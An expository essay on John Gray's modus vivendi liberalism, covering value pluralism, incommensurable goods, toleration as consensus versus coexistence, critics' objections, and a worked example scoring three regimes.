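# Modus vivendi liberalism and the denial of liberalism's universal authority

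## What John Gray claims and the ideas he uses

John Gray is a British political philosopher and an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics. He argues that liberal government, the kind that puts individual rights and freedom of choice first, is one legitimate form of government among several. He says this most bluntly in *Isaiah Berlin* (1995), his study of the Oxford philosopher, where he writes that if pluralism is true, liberal institutions "can have no universal authority" (p. 155). David Gordon quotes the sentence in *The Limits of Pluralism* (1996), a hostile review in The Mises Review that disputes nearly every step of the argument for it. Universal authority here means the claim that one kind of regime is the right or best one for every society. Gray can deny that claim without thinking that liberal government is bad or that people who live under it should want something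 else. He even allows that in present circumstances liberal institutions may have the best chance of meeting morality's minimum requirements, in a passage Michael Walzer quotes in his 1995 review for The New York Review of Books.

Gray's denial that liberalism has universal authority depends on value pluralism, the view that there are many real goods, that they conflict, and that no single good or scale ranks them all. If a friend shows you a poor novel she has spent six years writing, honesty and kindness are both real goods but call for different responses, and there is no common measure of how much of one is worth how much of the other. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the fullest statement of his political theory, Gray argues that such conflicts also arise within a single value. Justice may require a state to return land to the people it was taken from, and also to protect the families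 who have worked that land for generations since. He traces these conflicts to human needs, which he thinks place contradictory demands on anyone who tries to meet them all.

A way of life is a shared practice of living that realises some goods and gives up others. An observant Jewish family that shuts its shop every Saturday gains a day of rest and worship but loses a good day's trade. Gray offers loose criteria for a way of life rather than a strict definition. Several people must practise it across generations, have some sense of themselves as a group, be recognised as one by outsiders, and exclude some people. These criteria do not always settle whether two groups share a way of life. The two communities of Ulster might share one and quarrel over which state should govern them, or they might have two, given their opposed histories and their avoidance of intermarriage. Many people also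 belong to more than one way of life.

Gray insists on the term because he thinks recent liberal writers have misunderstood pluralism as a variety of personal ideals, which individuals choose in private much as they choose an ethnic restaurant. A state has to do little to accommodate that kind of variety. But people who share a way of life marry, raise children and pass on property by its rules, so they have a stake in what the law permits and who makes it.

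A regime is a political order with its basic institutions, liberal or not. An election that replaces one ruling party with another changes the government but not the regime, whereas a coup after which the army appoints the judges changes the regime. Legitimacy is a regime's right to rule, as distinct from its power to do so. A mugger and a tax office can both make a shopkeeper hand over money, but most shopkeepers think only the tax office has a right to demand it.

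People tolerate something when they dislike it or think it wrong and could hinder it, but leave it alone. A vegetarian landlord who lets his tenants roast meat is tolerant, but he would be indifferent if he had no opinion about meat. Gray believes that liberals have inherited two incompatible reasons for toleration: the hope that people will eventually agree on the best way to live, and the belief that they can live well in many ways.

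### Incommensurable goods and equal goods

Two goods or lives are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal in worth. Neither is better when they are equal in worth either, but the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, from whom Gray takes his definition, had a way of telling the two cases apart.

When two options are equally good, any improvement to one, however small, makes it the better option. If two envelopes each contain fifty pounds, for example, adding a pound to one makes it better. Raz gives the example of a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. If neither career is better for her, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better than it was, but few people would say that it would then be better than the musical one, so the two careers were not equal to begin with.

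Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh give the general form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025), using the philosopher Ruth Chang's name for it, the Small Improvement Argument. It involves two options, A and B, and a slightly better version of A, called A+.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equal in worth, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. The third premise rules that out, so A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal to it. The comparison always concerns a particular respect. Two careers may be incommensurable with respect to the sense of purpose they give but easy to rank for financial security.

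Philosophers dispute what the test proves. The most damaging reply to Gray is that the chooser may not know enough to rank the two careers. Perhaps music would be better for her, and she would see this with full information. In that case a correct ranking exists, and the lives only seem incommensurable because of human ignorance. The test cannot rule this out by itself, because it starts from judgements about the two careers that could be mistaken.

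John Broome and others appeal to vagueness instead. The word "bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs won't settle, and "better than" may have them too. On this account it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, whereas incommensurability would make it plainly false. Broome's argument needs a further principle about comparisons, which several critics have attacked with counterexamples. Even if Broome is right, the chooser still has no definite answer to find, so Gray would have to give up the word "incommensurability" but could keep much of what he uses it for.

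Chang herself concludes instead that we can compare Mozart and Michelangelo, even though neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and a small difference in creativity should not make comparison impossible, so he is comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang says that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If she is right, people can say more about incommensurable goods than that they differ, but they still cannot rank them.

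Gordon objects that a utilitarian, who measures all goods on one scale, could treat these hard choices as choices between roughly equal values, and that the third option in Raz's definition is a philosopher's construct that nobody meets in experience. The second objection seems weak, because people do meet the third option in ordinary life. For example, an extra hundred pounds a year does not usually decide the matter for someone torn between two jobs in different cities.

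Gray says that there may still be good reasons to prefer one incommensurable good to another. Walzer thinks that Gray's book on Berlin makes such choices sound more desperate than they are, and adds that reasons can be good without being conclusive. The clarinettist may choose music because of the teacher she has found, or because her friends play. But these reasons don't show that everyone else in her position would be wrong to choose law.

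### Relativism and scepticism

The theory that many lives are good and nobody can rank them invites the charge of relativism. Leo Strauss and the historian Arnaldo Momigliano made this charge against Isaiah Berlin. Berlin answered by distinguishing pluralism from relativism, as Joshua Cherniss and Henry Hardy discuss in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. A relativist treats a disagreement about human sacrifice like one about whether coffee is better white or black, with nothing more to discuss. A pluralist holds that we can understand other people's values as values, even where we refuse to live by them, and that some practices are wrong wherever they occur. Berlin's examples were slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers.

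Cherniss and Hardy object that mutual intelligibility does not separate pluralists from relativists, since in the coffee example I can understand that you like your coffee black. The common core of good and evil separates them better, and Gray relies on it. He writes that no kind of human life can go well without courage and prudence. Ways of life do better or worse at securing universal goods and holding off universal evils, and among regimes there are "some that are thoroughly illegitimate", a judgment that a relativist has no basis for making about somebody else's regime.

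Rodríguez-Fontenla (2021), in *Pluralismo de valores, liberalismo y modus vivendi en la teoría política de John Gray*, describes comparisons of states by the common core as blurred, because there are several universal goods and evils, they conflict with one another, and their content varies from place to place. That seems right, and it limits the judgements Gray can make. He can confidently condemn a slave state, but he will often be unable to say which of two orderly states is better when they balance liberty and security differently.

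Relativists and pluralists also disagree about conflict. In the relativist position, which Steven Lukes caricatured as "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals", each group has its own values, so no real conflict arises. For pluralists the conflict is real, because at least some of the competing values bind everybody, and it occurs within one culture and often within one person. Gray goes further than most, writing that what is praised in one way of life is condemned in another and that both judgments may be right, which he admits is a paradox.

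Gray's position on scepticism, the doubt that anyone can know what is good, is harder to determine. He rejects scepticism about particular goods. Two people who disagree over a peace treaty that lets war criminals go free may both know that peace and justice are good, but they cannot have both in full. Yet towards the end of *Two Faces of Liberalism* he writes that "it would be idle to deny that modus vivendi is a sceptical view". Modus vivendi is his name for an arrangement that parties in lasting disagreement accept as a way to live in peace. Enzo Rossi quotes the remark in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (2019) and finds it unclear whether Gray's pluralism is a theory about value itself or about the limits of what people can know of it.

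The remark does least harm to Gray's position if he is doubting that philosophy can identify one ideal regime. He needs some such reading, because a sceptic about good and evil in general could not call any regime illegitimate.

### Berlin's influence and Gray's changes of mind

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) was a historian of ideas at Oxford and the main source of Gray's pluralism. He opposed what he called monism, the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin rejected monism in ethics, especially the claim that the true answers fit together. In a private letter of 1968 he named "the unavoidability of conflicting ends" as his one genuine discovery. Berlin wrote essays and never a system. Gray built a system from those essays, so the position his book attributes to Berlin is partly Gray's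 own. Walzer thought the reconstruction impressive but doubted that Berlin would have wanted it. Berlin saw a natural affinity between pluralism and liberalism and held to both all his life, while Gray concluded that pluralism undermines liberalism wherever liberals claim universal authority.

In the 1980s, before he became a critic of liberalism, Gray published *Mill on Liberty: A Defence* and a sympathetic study of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, and he sided with the New Right around Margaret Thatcher. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona (2000), in *Old-fashioned rational liberalism on the ropes*, remembers meeting him at Oxford as that alliance was ending, and traces his later path through communitarian thought and green politics to the "Third Way" of Tony Blair's circle. In *Post-Liberalism* (1993) Gray held that the search for liberalism's philosophical foundations had failed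 and that this was no great loss because, in CRC Press's summary of the book, the inherited institutions of civil society supply all that people need. In 1995 he went further, denying liberalism's universal authority in *Isaiah Berlin* and extending the attack to the whole Enlightenment hope of a single rational civilisation in *Enlightenment's Wake*.

*Two Faces of Liberalism* is milder. In it, Gray identifies an older strand in the liberal tradition, the search for terms of peace, which he wants to keep. Glen Newey, in the London Review of Books (2001), compared him to an addict on methadone who cannot quite give liberalism up. In *The New Leviathans: Thoughts After Liberalism* (2023), Gray returns to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher of order and fear, and treats liberal civilisation as already past.

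Some critics have called Gray's changes of political allegiance inconsistent or opportunist. Rodríguez-Fontenla replies that he kept a pluralist outlook throughout, and his books support her reading at least from the early 1990s on. A change of allegiance would not make an argument invalid. But quotations from Gray need dates, because in 1995 he was mostly denying liberalism's universal authority, and by 2000 he was proposing what might replace it.

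The denial of liberalism's universal authority raises three questions. The first is whether it follows from value pluralism, or whether a consistent pluralist could still hold that liberal government is right everywhere. If it does follow, the second question is what should replace universal authority, both as a standard for judging which regimes are legitimate and as terms on which people with opposed ways of life can share a state. The third, newer question is whose values AI systems will follow in each place, now that companies supply the same systems to people who live under very different regimes.

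## Toleration as rational consensus and as peaceful coexistence

Gray uses the two incompatible reasons for toleration to separate the liberalism he rejects from the kind he wants to keep. In a seventeenth-century Protestant town that had stopped fining its Catholics, for example, one councillor might have voted for the change because he thought Catholics would see the truth sooner if nobody threatened them. Another might have given up expecting anyone to change religion and voted for it because the fines kept causing riots.

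The first councillor treats toleration as a means to rational consensus. He thinks that one way of life is best for everybody and that free discussion will lead people towards it. Liberals of this kind see their institutions as applications of universal principles, so they think every society ought to have them. The second councillor wants peaceful coexistence and sees liberal institutions as one means to it. A monarchy or an empire could pursue it by other means. Gray calls this "a project for coexistence that can be pursued in many regimes" at the start of *Two Faces of Liberalism* (quoted in Bacon 2010, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*).

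Gray also says that liberals who hope for consensus accept with regret that people live in many ways, whereas he wants people to welcome this variety. He adds that a society can live in peace without common values if it has common institutions. Alan Ryan, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2001, gives the example of neighbours who disagree about transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. They don't need to settle the question, but each needs to know that the other won't try to convert him by force.

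Gray puts John Locke, Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and Friedrich Hayek on the side of consensus, and Thomas Hobbes, David Hume, Isaiah Berlin and Michael Oakeshott on the side of coexistence. Jake Meador, who quotes the list in Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine he edits, found the distinction clarifying and applied it to present-day American factions, which are easier to sort than the philosophers. He put national conservatives and the progressive left together on the consensus side because both want to use politics to secure one best way of life.

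### Locke, Kant and Rawls

Gray reads Locke and John Stuart Mill as liberals who thought free people would eventually come to agree. Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) gives this reading some support. Locke thinks that there is only one true way to heaven, and that truth can prevail if governments do not interfere. He also argues that force cannot produce belief, so a magistrate who fines a dissenter can at best make him pretend to believe.

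But Locke refuses toleration to atheists, because he thinks promises and oaths cannot bind people who do not believe in God. He also refuses it to any church whose members owe obedience to a foreign prince, which most readers have taken to mean the Catholic Church. Locke fears that the rest of society could not rely on either group. This is a worry about the terms of peace, and it does not depend on the claim that atheists or Catholics live badly. Gray is right to place Locke's general theory of what governments may do in the tradition of rational consensus, but Locke's reasons for these exclusions would suit the second councillor.

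Gray's account of toleration as rational consensus conflates a claim about the best life with a claim about the best regime, and Kant's politics rests only on the second. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant says that every state should have a republican constitution, so he clearly believes in a universal regime. But he did not think the state should tell people how to be happy. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he wrote that a government that tried to make its subjects happy, as a father does his children, would be the greatest despotism imaginable.

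In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher Rawls rejected in advance the label of Enlightenment liberalism, by which he meant a complete and often secular outlook founded on reason. He starts from the fact that free people will go on disagreeing about the meaning of life. He then looks for an overlapping consensus, an agreement on principles of justice that each party endorses for its own moral reasons, and contrasts this with a mere modus vivendi.

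As Bacon reports, Gray credits Rawls with seeing that this disagreement comes from the free use of reason, but thinks he then forgets this by assuming that people share underlying liberal values. Gray denies that they do, even in the United States, where almost every group talks about rights. He says that a quarter of Americans support creationism and other fundamentalist causes and use the language of rights to advance them. He also complains that Rawls's political liberalism moves all fundamental questions from parliaments to a supreme court, leaving nothing important to decide through politics.

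These are serious criticisms, but they do not show that Rawls believed in a single best life. Gray concedes in passing that the later Rawls seems to have given up the ideal of universality, but says that this makes no difference to his own argument. It does matter for classifying Rawls, because Gray defines the consensus side partly by its prescription of a regime for everyone.

### Hobbes, Hume, Berlin and Oakeshott

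Hobbes belongs on the coexistence side because he thought that people share no final aim and that the state's first task is to stop them killing one another. In *Leviathan* (1651) he approved of toleration where it is safe. Ryan quotes his remark that the early Christians followed Paul, Cephas or Apollo as each man liked, and that this, "if it be done without Contention is perhaps the best". Where toleration causes contention, Hobbes thought the state must impose uniformity.

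Hobbes also wrote that a commonwealth is one person and should therefore offer God one form of public worship, chosen by the sovereign. He accepts that no state can force people to believe, and Newey (2001), in *How do you like your liberalism*, compares his grounds for this to Locke's. But Locke uses the point to limit what the magistrate may do, while Hobbes leaves the sovereign free to control all outward conduct. A Catholic under Hobbes's sovereign may believe in transubstantiation but can be forbidden to attend Mass. Going to Mass is a large part of being a Catholic, so this is not much toleration. Newey concludes that such a state gives freedom of worship no protection.

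Hobbes puts peace first, but he is a poor example of a liberal. Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, finds both liberal and genuinely illiberal components in his political theory, and argues that they are connected rather than the result of confusion. Hobbes also makes the universal claim that every commonwealth needs a sovereign with undivided power, though he allows that one man, a few or a whole assembly may rule. This is more permissive than Kant's demand for a republic, but the two positions differ only in degree.

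Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, rests the duty to obey governments on their usefulness. In his *History of England* he recommends paying the clergy a salary to make them lazy, because preachers who compete for followers tend to stir up their congregations against everyone else. He is judging religious policy by whether it keeps the peace. Yet even Hume designed an ideal constitution, in his essay "Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth", though he warned there against rash experiments on established governments.

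Gray had already expressed doubts about the two recent thinkers on this side, Berlin and Oakeshott. Berlin concluded from the plurality of goods that individuals need a protected area of negative liberty, or freedom from interference. Gray thinks this does not follow, because negative liberty is only one of the goods in conflict. Oakeshott, an English conservative philosopher, described an ideal of civil association, in which rules unite citizens who need no common purpose. In *Post-Liberalism*, as Bacon notes, Gray objected that a state with only formal rules to support its authority, and no shared culture, was moving towards Kant's position. Seven years later, he put Oakeshott and Kant on opposite sides.

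Ryan thinks Gray was right to count Berlin and Oakeshott as allies. He finds in this sort of liberalism the idea that people have several identities at once and don't need a state to save their souls or refine their tastes. But this idea differs from Hobbes's fear of civil war. A person may want peace with her neighbours without thinking they live well, and another may think many ways of life are good while wanting the state to protect individual choice above all. Horton, a political philosopher at Keele, makes the related argument that people can have practical reasons to tolerate one another and accept a modus vivendi, and that Gray confuses matters by tying both ideas to value pluralism.

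Most of the eight philosophers used both kinds of argument, depending on what they were defending, so the distinction is better for sorting arguments than philosophers.

### Do neutral rights depend on a view of the good life?

Kant's awkward position leads to a more general objection in Rossi's essay on Gray. Philosophers usually distinguish teleological from deontological liberals. Teleological liberals defend liberal institutions because they help people to live well, for example by making them autonomous. Deontological liberals defend them as a fair framework of rights that does not depend on any view about how to live. Rossi finds it "strikingly odd" that Gray labels both groups as seekers of consensus. The label plainly fits liberals who value autonomy, but those who believe in neutral rights are trying to let people with different ideals live together, which sounds much more like coexistence.

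Gray answers that neutral rights are an illusion. In an essay that Rossi quotes, Gray writes that principles of neutrality or equality acquire content only through "substantive judgements about human well-being". A Muslim baker, for example, might claim that freedom of religion entitles him to take Friday afternoons off. He has no claim if the right protects only his interest in believing what he likes, but he may have a good one if it protects his interest in worshipping with others. Nobody can apply the right without deciding which interest matters. Rossi says that disputes in the United States Supreme Court often come down to such disagreements, and he accepts Gray's answer for the sake of argument.

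The answer depends on the interest theory of rights, which says that rights exist to protect people's interests. Gray calls it a necessary truth that the good comes before the right, but this is too strong, because the will theory is a well-known alternative. It says that a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. A lender can demand repayment or forgive the debt, whether or not having this power benefits her. Still, Gray seems to be right that rights depend on some view of the good, because a will theorist has to decide which choices deserve protection, and it is difficult to see how anyone could do that without some idea of what matters to people.

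But we can say what people's interests are without saying which life is best. A hospital that feeds all its patients assumes that they need food, not that monks live better than soldiers. Rawls's list of primary goods, which includes liberties, opportunities and income, is supposed to be uncontroversial in the same way. Gray replies that people with different ways of life disagree about these goods too. A strong individualist, for instance, will want income to go to individuals, while others will want it to go to families. This disagreement shows that Rawls's list favours some lives over others, but not that Rawls thinks one life is best.

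Gray's belief in universal evils also rests on an account of human interests. If relying on such an account were enough to put a theory on the side of rational consensus, Gray's own theory would belong there too.

Newey asks whether neutrality is a third face of liberalism, since neutral liberals make universal claims but try to keep them morally modest. He thinks Gray could say no, because neutral liberals cannot justify a liberal state from modest premises. Rawls, for example, begins with a notion of reasonable belief that almost anyone could accept. By the end, Newey says, Rawls's "reasonable" people are those who already accept liberal morality.

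A reviewer for the Hoover Institution objects to Gray's account of the consensus side by distinguishing Locke and Mill, who hoped that toleration would eventually produce agreement about how to live, from Hayek, Raz and Rawls, who expected the disagreement to last and looked for principles of justice that stood above it. Apart from Rawls in his later work, these writers can still share the belief that one kind of regime is right for everybody. Gray's attack on universal authority requires only that they hold this belief, so the objection damages his history of liberalism more than his main argument.

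### Is coexistence still liberal?

Horton (2018), in *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi*, complains that Gray often writes as though he were attacking liberalism as a whole, when he is supposed to be defending one face of it, and that he is vague about what makes that face liberal. Gray's earlier work shows how the confusion arose. *Agonistic Liberalism*, which he wrote while still at Oxford (online 2009), begins with the claim that traditional liberalism is a universalist theory "in all of its varieties". On that account there was no second face to defend. By 2000 Gray had found one, but he kept much of the language of his earlier attack.

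The complaint seems fair, because if the coexistence view allows many kinds of regime, including illiberal ones, a person can hold it without being a liberal. Newey suspects that once Gray has taken away liberalism's foundations, what remains "is not a face, but a skull". Gray could reply that liberals invented this way of thinking about religious conflict, but that would only be a claim about its origin.

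Gray later changed his mind about which philosopher best represents toleration as peaceful coexistence. *Two Faces of Liberalism* recommends a step back from Kant to Hobbes. But in *Reply to Critics* (2006), Gray wrote that value pluralism implies "a Spinozan variety of modus vivendi", which Horton reads as a partial retreat from Hobbes. Baruch Spinoza, a Dutch philosopher of the generation after Hobbes, agrees with him in the *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that the sovereign should control public worship. But Spinoza also argues that the state should let people think and say what they like, because laws against opinions provoke the people a state most needs and make it less secure.

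Spinoza defends freedom of speech as a means to peace, whereas Hobbes mostly uses peace to justify the sovereign's power. Spinoza's argument would help Gray with the difficulty about Catholics under Hobbes's sovereign. It gives Gray a reason to expect some toleration from a state concerned with its own security, although that reason fails wherever repression keeps the state secure.

Spinoza is not a perfect ally either. In *Agonistic Liberalism*, Gray had called him a "proto-liberal" who believed in a best regime, though one Spinoza thought rare and short-lived. Gray also did not abandon Hobbes. In the opening chapter of *The New Leviathans* (2023), he describes Hobbes as a liberal, and perhaps the only one still worth attention, as Macmillan's *The return of Leviathan* shows. The 2006 statement is probably best read as a correction to his use of Hobbes rather than a conversion.

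### Should the state fund religious schools?

Suppose that a state pays for secular schools, and that Catholic and Muslim groups ask for the same grant per pupil. A liberal who thinks the best life is an autonomous one will ask whether pupils at these religious schools grow up able to question what they were taught, and to leave the religion if they want to. To find out, she would have to follow them into adult life and compare them with people from secular schools. She would also have to allow for differences that come from home, since religious parents choose religious schools.

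A liberal who believes in neutral rights will ask whether the state treats everyone fairly. He needs to know who gets the grant and on what conditions, and whether every family that wants a secular school has one within reach. He also has to decide which rights count. Parents may claim a right to bring up their children in their faith, taxpayers a right not to pay for worship they reject, and children a right to an education their parents would not have chosen. Gray's point about interests applies here, because the liberal cannot tell from the list of rights which should give way.

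Someone who wants peaceful coexistence will ask how the groups will respond if the state grants or refuses the money. If it refuses, Muslim parents might open unregistered schools and have less to do with their neighbours. If it agrees, children who never meet might grow up more hostile to one another. The useful evidence is local: records of violence, surveys of trust between the communities, and what happened when the state last changed its policy. A result from Belgium might not apply to Nigeria, or even to Belgium thirty years later.

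All three could still support the same law. It might give every religious group the grant on equal terms, require a common curriculum, send in inspectors, and let parents withdraw their children from worship. The believer in autonomy likes the curriculum because it gives pupils something to compare their religion with. The believer in rights likes the equal terms. The seeker of coexistence likes them too, because they leave no group with a grievance about money, and also likes the inspectors, because they can stop a school from teaching its pupils to hate their neighbours.

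Rossi would expect this agreement. He takes Gray's distinction to be about how liberals justify their institutions, and thinks that liberals who adopted modus vivendi would pass much the same laws as before. How they justify a law matters more when circumstances change. If equal funding began to cause riots, people who supported it for the sake of coexistence would have a reason to reconsider it, while people who supported it as a matter of rights would have a reason to protect it with more police.

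A believer in rights and a seeker of coexistence may also disagree about a peaceful country. Imagine that the state funds only the majority church's schools and that the minorities don't mind, because their children can skip the prayers. The believer in rights will still object to the unequal treatment, but the seeker of coexistence may see no problem. Ryan gives a similar case from Britain, where the law requires schools to hold a loosely religious assembly and lets unbelievers stay away. In the United States this would violate the separation of church and state. Ryan agrees with Gray that we have no grounds for calling one arrangement right and the other wrong, although he thinks a sympathetic reader of Rawls might reach much the same conclusion.

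Coexistence leads to a less comfortable answer if a sect wants money for schools that stop teaching girls at ten. One writer in Prospect's *What is a liberal society* wonders whether he should follow Gray and vote to let a sect deprive girls of an education, and admits that he doesn't know on what basis to decide. A believer in autonomy would refuse the money, as would anyone who thinks children have a right to schooling. For someone who cares only about peace, the decision depends on how much trouble the sect could cause, which seems the wrong basis for deciding whether girls are educated. Gray can appeal to the universal evils that he thinks governments must prevent, but he would then be relying on a moral standard that does not come from the search for peace.

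## The argument from plural values against liberalism's universal authority

Gray prefers coexistence to consensus because he thinks reason cannot settle which goods a society should put first. In the mid-1990s he used the term "agonistic liberalism" for the kind of liberalism that is compatible with this view. In the collection *Enlightenment's Wake*, which reprints his article on the subject, Gray (1995) takes the word "agonistic" from the Greek *agon*, which means both a contest and the conflict between characters in a tragedy.

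An agonistic liberal accepts that people sometimes have to choose between two goods when neither is better. Gray calls this radical choice, and in 1995 he described it as a decision or commitment without grounds. He borrows an example from Raz about someone who gives up family life for a career at sea. Raz thinks the sailor is giving up one kind of good for another, and that there is often no answer to whether he gained more than he lost. If happiness were the only good, the sailor would instead be exchanging a smaller amount of it for a larger one.

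Gray thinks that societies are in the same position as the sailor. The Danes, for example, have a free press and independent courts because of Denmark's history. A Dane can value and defend these institutions without proving that Singaporeans ought to copy them. In Gray's account, her loyalty is to a particular culture, usually a national one, and its institutions, rather than to principles that every rational person must accept. He compares human identities to natural languages. Few Danes think that Danish is the best language, but they go on speaking it. The comparison fails for coercion, because a government can imprison people who reject its culture, but people are not imprisoned for speaking a language badly.

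Gray soon gave up agonistic liberalism. He had thought that liberal institutions had some advantage over others because they were more hospitable to plural values, but in a later chapter of the same book he says that they have no special privileges of any kind. His argument against liberalism's universal authority is the same in both positions.

### The four premises

Gray does not number the steps of his argument, but it has this structure:

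1. Some basic goods are incommensurable.
2. Ways of life and regimes embody different sets of these goods.
3. Liberal regimes put some goods, such as personal liberty, generally first.
4. Reason supports no such general ranking.

So liberal regimes have no universal authority.

The first premise is plausible but hard to prove, since people may fail to rank two goods only because they know too little. The political theorist George Crowder is a pluralist, but he concedes in *The Philosophy of History* (2017) that he knows of no conclusive argument for pluralism. He calls pluralism a safe wager because philosophers have looked for a master rule for ranking goods for over two thousand years without finding a convincing one, and because people regret the goods they give up even when they are confident they chose well.

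The regret is weaker evidence than Crowder thinks. Raz's sailor may miss his children even if a life at sea is better for him. His regret suggests that family life and sailing are different kinds of good, but not that nobody can rank them.

Gray supports the second premise by claiming that some goods need social structures that cannot exist together. In a village where sons inherit their fathers' craft, for example, potters may reach a standard that takes several generations to develop. If the sons are free to leave for the city, they gain a choice of occupation, but the craft may die. Gordon replies in The Mises Review's *A Totalism of His Own* (2001) that the best life does not have to include every good. The life of St Paul might be better than that of Achilles, even though Achilles had virtues that Paul lacked. Gordon is right, so the second premise shows only that no regime has every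 good.

Gray's examples of successful regimes that do not follow the Western model are Singapore, Japan and, more tentatively, China. In 1995 he expected the East Asian societies to overtake the West in living standards while keeping their people safe and their common culture intact. He also expected the most individualist Western countries to decline steeply. Japan is an odd example, since it has had a liberal constitution since 1947. South Korea and Taiwan also became democracies as they grew rich. Singapore fits his argument better, but one small and very prosperous city does not show that many non-liberal regimes can do as well.

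Gordon objects to the third premise, arguing that liberals may not be ranking goods at all. A follower of Locke can hold that the state must never take people's property to pay for welfare, while admitting that property and help for the poor are incommensurable. He follows a fixed rule and makes no claim about which good is worth more. But this rule settles every conflict in favour of property, and a poor person who loses by it can reasonably ask why it should apply everywhere. If the Lockean answers that property matters more, he has ranked the goods after all. If he answers that the rule belongs to the common core of morality, as Gordon suggests, he has to explain why so many decent societies have done without it.

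The fourth premise needs the most support. Crowder (2006), in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, describes two ways a monist might rank all goods. One good might override the rest, like Plato's Form of the Good, or all goods might be measured in a common unit, like Jeremy Bentham's utility. Showing that there is no common unit does not rule out an overriding good. Gordon notes that W. D. Ross and H. A. Prichard, British philosophers of the early twentieth century, thought one value could outrank another without containing more of some common unit.

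If two goods are incommensurable in Gray's sense, neither is better than the other, so neither can override the other. But the first premise is only that some goods are incommensurable. Liberty might still outrank order, even if nobody can rank a career in music against one in law. Gray therefore has to show that liberty itself is among the goods that cannot be ranked.

His best evidence comes from cases in which people trade liberty for something else. Residents of a city with a high murder rate may accept random police searches that people in a quiet town would find outrageous, and neither group seems to be mistaken. Almost nobody would give up all public order for a tiny gain in liberty. These cases are strong evidence against the view that liberty always comes first, but weaker evidence against the view that it usually does, which is all that many liberals believe.

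The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a regime can have universal authority only if reason ranks its leading goods first everywhere. Liberals could reject this by arguing that liberal regimes do better than others on every good, or that liberal rights let people rank goods for themselves. Gray himself says in the 1995 article that pluralism has no strict logical implications for the design of liberal institutions.

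### An example with three regimes

Suppose we score three regimes out of ten on liberty, order and shared tradition. A is a liberal regime. B has less liberty than A but more order and a stronger shared tradition. C does badly on all three. We can then weight the scores in two ways before adding them up. The first gives liberty a weight of 0.6 and the other two goods 0.2 each. The second gives liberty 0.2 and the others 0.4 each.

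| Regime | Liberty | Order | Shared tradition | Total, liberty weighted most | Total, order and tradition weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

A's first total, for example, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.4. A is better than B with the first set of weights and worse with the second. If order and tradition share the remaining weight equally, A is better whenever liberty's weight is more than three sevenths, or about 0.43.

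Someone who believes in a common scale will say that one set of weights is correct, even if we have not found it. A strict pluralist thinks there is no such scale, and so no fact about how much order makes up for a loss of liberty. On her view the totals mean nothing, and even the scores are misleading, because they make a 9 for liberty look like more of something than an 8 for order.

C is still worse than A and B. Both have more liberty, order and shared tradition than C, so they rank above it whatever weights we give these goods, and even if the goods have no weights. This only requires ranking the regimes on each good separately, without comparing one good with another. Pluralism therefore leaves A and B unranked against each other without making every regime acceptable.

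The example also shows that one of Gordon's objections to Gray is wrong. Gray writes in *Two Faces of Liberalism* that two goods may be incommensurable with each other and yet comparable with other things. In The Mises Review, Gordon calls this a gross fallacy because, he argues, a third option that is comparable with one of the two goods cannot be comparable with the other. This is true of the slightly improved option in Raz's test, but not of every option. A and B are both better than C, so both are comparable with C.

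Gordon is more convincing when he says that a third option could be better than both members of an incommensurable pair. A regime that scored 10, 9 and 9 would be better than A and better than B, although A and B would remain unranked. Gray has to say that no such regime is possible, because the freedom that earns a 10 for liberty would weaken the traditions that earn a 9. This may well be true of the potters' village, but it is a claim about how societies work, and philosophical arguments about incommensurability cannot establish it.

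A police state that scores 1, 9 and 2 raises a different difficulty. It is more orderly than A or B, so it is not worse than either on every good, and the test that ruled out C does not rule it out. Gray knows about this problem. In an interview quoted in Polanowska-Sygulska's *The Value-Pluralism and Liberalism Problem Revisited* (2019), he says that a fanatic could accept the pluralist's whole list of goods but attach weight to only one or two. He gives the example of a Nazi who admits that mercy is a good but hardly cares about it, and wonders how a pluralist who refuses to rank goods can argue with such a person. To condemn the police state, Gray needs a minimum that every regime must meet, however well it does on some other good.

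### Is liberalism a framework or a way of life?

Crowder was at first a severe critic of liberals who appealed to pluralism, but he later changed his mind. In *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, Crowder (1998) argues that Gray is wrong to treat liberalism as merely one form of life among others. He says that values can be incommensurable without making whole forms of life absolutely incommensurable. Crowder is right about this, as regime C shows, but Gray can agree, because he accepts that some ways of life are better than others. Crowder needs a further argument to show that A is better than B.

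Crowder sees liberalism as a framework in which people can follow many ways of life. He starts from the claim that many different goods really do make human lives better, so a society should neglect one of them only for a good reason. Any political framework will exclude some goods, but pluralists should prefer one that lets people pursue as wide a range as possible. Liberal rights seem to do this better than the alternatives. A liberal city can contain a convent, a commune and a street of stockbrokers, but a state that imposed the convent's rules on everybody would exclude the other two. Crowder adds that people in such a city have to choose among goods that no rule can rank for them, so they need to think for themselves. This gives the state a reason to promote personal autonomy.

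Polanowska-Sygulska once accused Crowder of illegitimately inferring that diversity is good from the fact that people value many things. Crowder replied that he had started from a value judgement, namely that certain goods contribute to human well-being, and she accepted that this answered her objection.

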